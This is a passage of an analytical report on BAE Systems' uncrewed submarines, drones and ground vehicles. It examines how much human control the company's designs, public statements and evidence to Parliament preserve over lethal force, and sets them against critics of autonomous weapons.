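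Thurman said that Herne can release payloads from its underside, "which allows it to launch torpedoes". *BAE plans trials of updated Herne XLAUV* (Dee, 2026) names Sting Ray, BAE's own lightweight torpedo, as one candidate. Torpedoes are an option for later, since BAE is preparing a surveillance version first (European Security & Defence, 2025). There is no report of Herne firing anything.

If Herne carries torpedoes, it could come up to get a commander's permission before each launch, but it might then be detected or lose the target. Alternatively, a commander could give permission before the submarine left, limited to a certain area, period and type of target. This would be an underwater kill box, which the ministry's standard could allow. A submerged target is much less likely than a boat to have civilians aboard, but it might belong to an ally or a neutral country, which is hard to determine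 by sonar.

BAE Systems trained an AI model to detect ships using recordings of civilian vessels, then tested it on classified sonar data, where the company says it was more than 85% accurate. BAE hopes eventually to put the tool into both crewed and uncrewed submarines. That accuracy can help a sonar operator ignore background noise, but it would be alarmingly low as the basis for an attack, particularly since detecting a ship is easier than establishing whose it is.

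Trevithick (2026), in *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K.*, reported a torpedo launch from Excalibur, an uncrewed submarine from the British company MSubs and a rival to Herne.

#### Where Herne stands

BAE originally wanted Herne ready for sale by mid-2026, then moved the date to the end of the year. In June 2026 Dee reported that a redesigned version would enter the water that year, with trials in Canada in 2027. Even if BAE meets the new date, cautious customers may want to wait for the trial results.

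The Royal Navy could become a customer through Type 93, its programme for extra-large uncrewed submarines. *Britain calls in industry for fleet of drone submarines* (Allison, 2026) reports that the navy invited companies to register their interest on 12 October 2026, before setting any requirement. Shephard's *All eyes on Royal Navy’s Type 93 market engagement* named Herne and Excalibur as contenders and reported that the navy also wanted to hear from AI specialists and autonomy developers. So the navy still has time to specify who must approve an attack, and how, before it chooses a vessel.

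### Malloy's drones and Project Nyx

BAE bought Malloy Aeronautics, a British maker of cargo drones, in 2024. The Ministry of Defence has bought Malloy's T-150, which can move supplies without putting a driver or helicopter crew at risk. Malloy also took part in a trial at Portland in which an uncrewed aircraft dropped sensors for hunting submarines, according to BAE Systems' *Full steam ahead*.

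Drones that can carry supplies can also carry weapons. In 2023, before BAE owned Malloy, a Malloy drone reportedly released a torpedo in a trial. BAE has since worked on fitting a missile to one of its uncrewed aircraft, according to an earlier edition of BAE Systems' *Innovators*. Trials like these show that an aircraft can carry and release a weapon safely, which does not require any autonomy in choosing the target.

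The T-150 also featured in Project Hera, the simulated trial with a Typhoon. BAE Systems has since described a strike from the trial, in which one group of drones found a designated target and sent its position to the cockpit. The pilot then authorised a second group to attack it with jamming and weapons, while two separate sets of software rules kept the drones within the mission's limits. The pilot's decision was more specific than with the kill box, because the drones had found the target before the pilot approved the strike. BAE does not specify which drones carried the simulated weapons.

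BAE is also developing an AI controller that would let one person direct a drone swarm in ordinary language, for example by telling it to search an area for casualties. Each drone would carry its own AI agent, so the swarm could keep working if it lost a drone or had to stay off the radio. The drones would need human approval for anything beyond the permissions already given, so the operator's control would depend on how broad those permissions were. If they covered only searching, the operator would have to approve any attack, but broader permissions could let the swarm attack without further approval.

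BAE has also entered the British Army's Project Nyx, a competition for drones to accompany Apache attack helicopters. An Apache crew would face much the same workload problem as a Typhoon pilot.

### Atlas

BAE's Australian business is developing Atlas, an uncrewed ground vehicle that could carry supplies or a turret with a cannon. BAE announced a "high-speed autonomous milestone" for Atlas, but the vehicle reached its top speed of 50 kilometres an hour under remote control. In a separate demonstration of autonomy, it followed a set route and steered around obstacles, but BAE does not say how fast it was going.

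Driving cross-country is harder for a machine than crossing open water, because the ground is full of ditches, soft patches and things that look solid but are not. James Gavin, a Ministry of Defence official who wrote for the same edition of *Innovators*, thought true off-road autonomy was "likely to be decades away". Until then, Atlas may need a remote driver on difficult ground, though the army could still automate the gun.

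## What BAE Systems says about human control, in public and to Parliament

BAE made its plainest public promise about human control in December 2020. In *Opportunities in autonomy*, Dave Short, a technology director at BAE, wrote that "there should always be a 'human in the loop'" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force, and called this "our position" (Short, 2020). A strict reading would rule out the concept BAE described in 2026, in which a pilot authorises drones to attack whatever enters a kill box. But Short did not say what counts as a decision, so BAE could argue that the key decision is drawing the box.

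Later statements by BAE staff are looser. David Henstock, who leads data science at Digital Intelligence, called human control "a core principle" in May 2026. In *Pioneering AI in defence* (2026), he wrote that operators must have training and the power to override what an AI produces. That power alone puts a person on the loop, not in it. Henstock was writing about AI in general, including software that only gives advice, so this may not be a deliberate retreat from Short's position. He also argued that ethical adoption must evolve with "the tempo of operations", which a customer under time pressure could take as a reason to supervise less.

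Nick Sinnott, also of Digital Intelligence, said that in critical areas "there are decisions we don't want a machine to make". He was quoted in *How ‘safe and responsible’ AI can boost the UK defence sector*, a sponsored article from Business and Industry. Sinnott wanted AI to bring information together for human decision-makers but did not list the decisions machines should never make.

### Essays and company policy

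None of these writers cites a company-wide policy on AI in weapons. Henstock recommends building on the Ministry of Defence's guidance and other existing standards instead of writing new ones. That is sensible for British contracts, but a foreign customer could not tell from it what BAE would refuse to build.

BAE Systems does not mention AI or autonomous weapons in its 2026 human rights statement. The company promises to respect human rights in activities under its "full, direct control", which seems to exclude what customers do with its products. It also has internal controls on what it sells and to whom, and product safety systems meant to reduce unintentional harm. Both could in principle apply to an autonomous weapon that might attack the wrong people, but BAE does not explain how.

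BAE requires employees to follow its Code of Conduct and group policies. An engineer who designed a weapon that fired without approval would be going against Short's article, but the article is an essay and alone gives nobody a way to enforce it. In the 2025 annual report, BAE Systems' chair, Cressida Hogg, cited the growing impact of AI as a commercial reason to make the product range "fit for the future".

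Mivy James, then digital transformation director at the company's cyber and intelligence business, offered the broadest discussion of AI ethics among these essays. James (2021), in *Seven ethical considerations for artificial intelligence*, advised organisations to:

1. Ask whether they should use AI for a task, as well as whether they can, because of the effect on jobs.
2. Consider how far they can tolerate mistakes by machines.
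3. Weigh the risks of different levels of automation in each situation.
4. Improve standards for sharing data, so that the public trusts how government uses it.
5. Check the quality and origin of the data behind decisions.
6. Know how to expand an experiment securely, and accept that some will never grow.
7. Refuse to tolerate bias, by using varied data and diverse teams.

Most of this advice is general, but the third point is the most relevant to weapons. James argues against automation where the need is low and a failure would do great harm, but would accept more risk where the need is high. His example of high need is an automated response to a hypersonic missile. That is a relatively easy case because the missile has nobody aboard. The same reasoning is harder to apply to an attack on a vehicle, and in wartime commanders may think almost every need is high.

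James also suggests using several separate machines and checking whether they agree, much as a jury does. Engineers already do this in safety-critical systems. It works best when the machines make different mistakes, but three programs trained on the same pictures of missile launchers may all mistake the same decoy for a real launcher.

### The governance layer

Robert Merryweather, BAE's group technology director, described in September 2026 how software could enforce human control. The essay, BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), divides the work among four kinds of software:

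- **Reflexes** respond almost instantly, for example to avoid a collision or obey an urgent human command.
- **Tactical reasoning** handles events as they unfold. If a drone detects an unfamiliar radio signal, it might move to improve reception while another drone goes to take a look.
- **Mission planning** keeps revising the overall plan, taking account of endurance, sensor coverage, communications and which drones are available.
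- **The governance layer** checks every proposed action before a drone carries it out. It applies fixed constraints, including the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geographical limits.

The governance layer is "deterministic", meaning the same input always produces the same result. It makes no suggestions of its own, and it checks a quick tactical response the same way it checks a step in a long-term plan.

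Merryweather's example is a search for mobile air-defence systems that threaten a brigade's advance. An operator tells a team of drones to identify threats in an area, recommend the safest opportunity to neutralise them and move into position. The drones find a target, work out a route, choose the best drone for the strike and calculate the probability of success, then stop because a person has to make the next decision.

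This is human control in the strict sense, largely because the operator asked for a recommendation and for drones in position, not for an attack. If the order had been to destroy any air-defence system in the area before noon, and a commander had authorised this in advance, the authorisation would have been valid and the governance layer could have let the strike go ahead. The layer enforces whatever permission people have given, so it is equally compatible with approval of each target and with a kill box. Merryweather does not say that BAE would insist on one or the other.

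The layer could still be valuable, because a fixed rule could block an unauthorised strike even if a planning program concluded that striking immediately gave the best chance of success. Engineers can also test a short set of rules much more thoroughly than a machine-learning system. But Merryweather gives no test results and does not say who can change the rules or whether they can do so during a mission.

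#### What fixed rules cannot check

A rule that permits attacks only on missile launchers depends on something else to identify a launcher. Short's article gives a car's airbag as an example of a deterministic system, because it inflates when sensors detect a crash. The airbag likewise depends on its sensors. If a sensor wrongly detects a crash, the airbag still follows its rule and inflates.

The problem gets worse when real targets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area contains 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers. The recognition software identifies 95% of the launchers but mistakes 5% of the other vehicles for launchers. It will flag nine or ten launchers and about 50 other vehicles. All of them would satisfy a "launchers only" rule, although about five in six would not be launchers.

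Checking with a second sensor helps a great deal, and Merryweather's drones seek visual confirmation. If the second sensor were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about nine launchers would remain on the list, with only two or three other vehicles. An enemy would try to defeat this check with decoys that fool both sensors. The governance layer could require both sensors to agree, but it could not detect when both were wrong.

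Human authorisation is supposed to catch any remaining errors. But the person giving it may see only what the drones send, a recommended strike and a high estimated probability of success. Legal experts and software engineers warned the Lords about "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*. Operators are a real check on the software when they have time, an independent source of information and permission to say no, but probably not when they have to approve six strikes in a minute.

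Those witnesses also said that AI could not judge whether an attack was proportionate, and probably never would. Some future AI may be able to, but a deterministic rule-checker is unlikely to. Software can easily check whether a drone is inside a boundary, but the law of armed conflict also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and deciding that takes judgement. Programmers could substitute a simpler rule, such as no strikes within 200 metres of a school, or make the software refer every doubtful case to a person. The simpler rule would miss cases that nobody anticipated, and referring cases to a person would need a working radio link.

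Merryweather compares the drones to soldiers, who act within delegated authority and refer back to their superiors when circumstances change. The comparison works well for permissions but less well for changed circumstances. A soldier may notice that the men around a launcher are trying to surrender, even if the orders don't mention surrender. The software would need to recognise the surrender and have a rule for it. Soldiers can also face trial for what they do, whereas responsibility for a drone must rest with the people who designed, authorised and used it.

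As with Nautomate, BAE keeps the AI "brain" of its uncrewed systems separate from their core safety systems. *How could autonomy generate greater combat mass?* (Merryweather, 2026) compares updating the brain to training a pilot without recertifying the aircraft. This separation should help customers respond quickly to new enemy tactics. But an update that made the brain worse at recognising launchers could lead to more wrongful attacks even if every safety rule stayed the same. A customer would therefore need to retest target recognition after each relevant change.

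### Evidence to Parliament

On 8 June 2023 Lord Sedwill, a member of BAE's board, confirmed to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that BAE had sent it written evidence. He declared his interest in BAE but was appearing as a former National Security Adviser, and his views in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) are personal.

Sedwill thought people exercised control mainly by setting the rules of engagement and deciding when to use a system: "Once engaged, the systems will be autonomous." This is a much looser idea of control than Short's human in the loop. Sedwill said people could not take part directly in defending against a swarm of hypersonic drones, and that the defence might be entirely autonomous if it could tell friend from foe with complete confidence. For attacks, Sedwill wanted "much closer human control" over the choice of systems to deploy.

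Taken literally, the condition about friend and foe would rule out the autonomous defence Sedwill was describing, because no sensor can tell them apart with complete confidence. In practice, someone would have to decide how many mistakes were acceptable, the question James had raised two years earlier.

Sedwill also distinguished between giving autonomy to a single weapon and handing an entire command system to an algorithm. Sedwill imagined a British missile defence that identified threats and launched interceptors by itself, and called this "qualitatively different" from individual autonomous weapons. Drone teams fall somewhere between the two. Merryweather's drones decide together which of them should search, confirm and strike, a decision a commander once made.

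To keep such systems under control, Sedwill wanted rules that could not be amended and that auditors could inspect, perhaps with the help of another AI. BAE's governance layer resembles this idea. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a University of Sydney professor who had worked at the Ministry of Defence, told the same session that testing could never guarantee how code would behave in every circumstance. Researchers were trying to prove mathematically that an algorithm "does only this and no more", but in 2023 Durrant-Whyte did not expect the method to be ready soon. Such a proof is more feasible for a small set of fixed rules than for a large machine-learning model. It would establish how the rules respond to a report that a vehicle is a launcher, but not whether the report is true.

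BAE sent written evidence to MPs' 2024 inquiry into defence AI but did not give oral evidence. The industry witnesses came from Lockheed Martin, Leonardo, Anduril, Palantir and Faculty, according to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). MPs would probably not have pressed BAE on lethal force anyway, because they had decided not to repeat the Lords' work on the subject and did not invite evidence on it.

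The resulting report, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), urged the ministry to become more comfortable with taking risks and developing products rapidly. It also noted that some Ukrainian drones use AI to find and attack targets when jamming cuts them off from their pilots. A governance layer that required approval for each strike would be as vulnerable to jamming as Taranis.

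### Influence on government

BAE has close links with the officials and ministers who set the rules. One of its engineers sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel. Its chief executive, Charles Woodburn, has co-chaired the Defence Industrial Joint Council with Luke Pollard, then minister for defence readiness and industry. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness described the council as a formal channel between industry and the ministry. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) shows that BAE's managing director of government relations, Adam Forgiel-Jenkins, also appeared before MPs in March 2025, but the subject was industrial strategy.

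Trade bodies give arms companies another way to influence policy. ADS, which represents aerospace and defence companies, and techUK, which represents technology companies, sent evidence to the Commons inquiry. techUK (2024) drew on contributions from large prime contractors and small companies. Its submission covered skills, supply chains and cooperation with Australia and the United States. BAE is a prime contractor, but that does not prove it contributed. These contacts give BAE plenty of chances to make its case to government, but they are not evidence that it has lobbied for looser rules on autonomous weapons.

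### A treaty, and the critics

Short, James, Henstock and Merryweather do not discuss a treaty on autonomous weapons in these essays. Sedwill told the Lords that arms control agreements would probably have a role, with inspectors checking code instead of counting missiles. But he doubted that an international regulator could control autonomous weapons effectively, and preferred to adapt existing arms control. Checking code would be hard, since a government could show inspectors one version and install another the next day.

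The Lords committee was open to either a binding treaty or non-binding measures, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*. In the UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers relied on existing international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. Supporters of a treaty can accept that this law applies to autonomous weapons and still want clearer limits, because it does not limit how long a drone may search for targets on its own or over how large an area.

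Before ministers refused to define an autonomous weapon, the ministry had argued that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks, according to the UK Parliament's summary of the inquiry. The committee answered that other countries had adopted flexible definitions not tied to a particular technology. Its chairman, Lord Lisvane, disputed the government's refusal again when peers debated the report on 19 April 2024, according to the House of Lords (2024). The committee's argument is stronger, because a definition can be broad enough to last, and without one it is difficult to test a minister's assurance that Britain has no such weapons.

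The campaign group Article 36 (2023) proposed to the inquiry that a weapon be defined as autonomous if sensor data determines when and where it applies force after a person has activated it. A drone guarding a kill box would count, even though a pilot had authorised the box. The group also wanted the government to answer specific questions about what "context appropriate human involvement" requires. This demand is probably the strongest criticism of the British position, because it does not depend on any prediction about AI. Even if different settings need different kinds of control, ministers could publish minimum requirements for each.

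Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, doubts that the government is willing to slow down. The group's Peter Burt told Computer Weekly that the government was "racing ahead". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) pointed out that the committee's members came from the political and security establishment and that their conclusions were "hardly radical". Yet even they thought the government must ensure human control at every stage, from design to deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, the government replied that its whole approach was already cautious, while also giving priority to military capability. Critics told the magazine that ministers were only confirming a course they had already chosen.

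BAE's essays contain a partial answer to the critics. Short argued that humans are unpredictable too, and that people trust them because of their training and past performance. Short thought machines could earn trust in the same way, and expected autonomous cars to reduce road deaths. The argument is persuasive for cars, which produce a lot of evidence by driving in ordinary traffic every day. Weapons produce much less, and the enemy is trying to make them fail, so a system that performs well on a range in Scotland may do badly against an army that has studied it.

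The critics' concern about targeting also applies when people remain in charge. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) links British plans for AI targeting to an American Tomahawk strike on a primary school in Iran on 28 February 2026. The group says the strike killed at least 157 people, most of them children, and that the Pentagon had not published its investigation more than six months later. Until the cause is public, the case is weak evidence about AI in particular. But if bad information about the building caused the strike, a rule requiring human approval would have prevented it only if the person giving approval had a way to discover the mistake.
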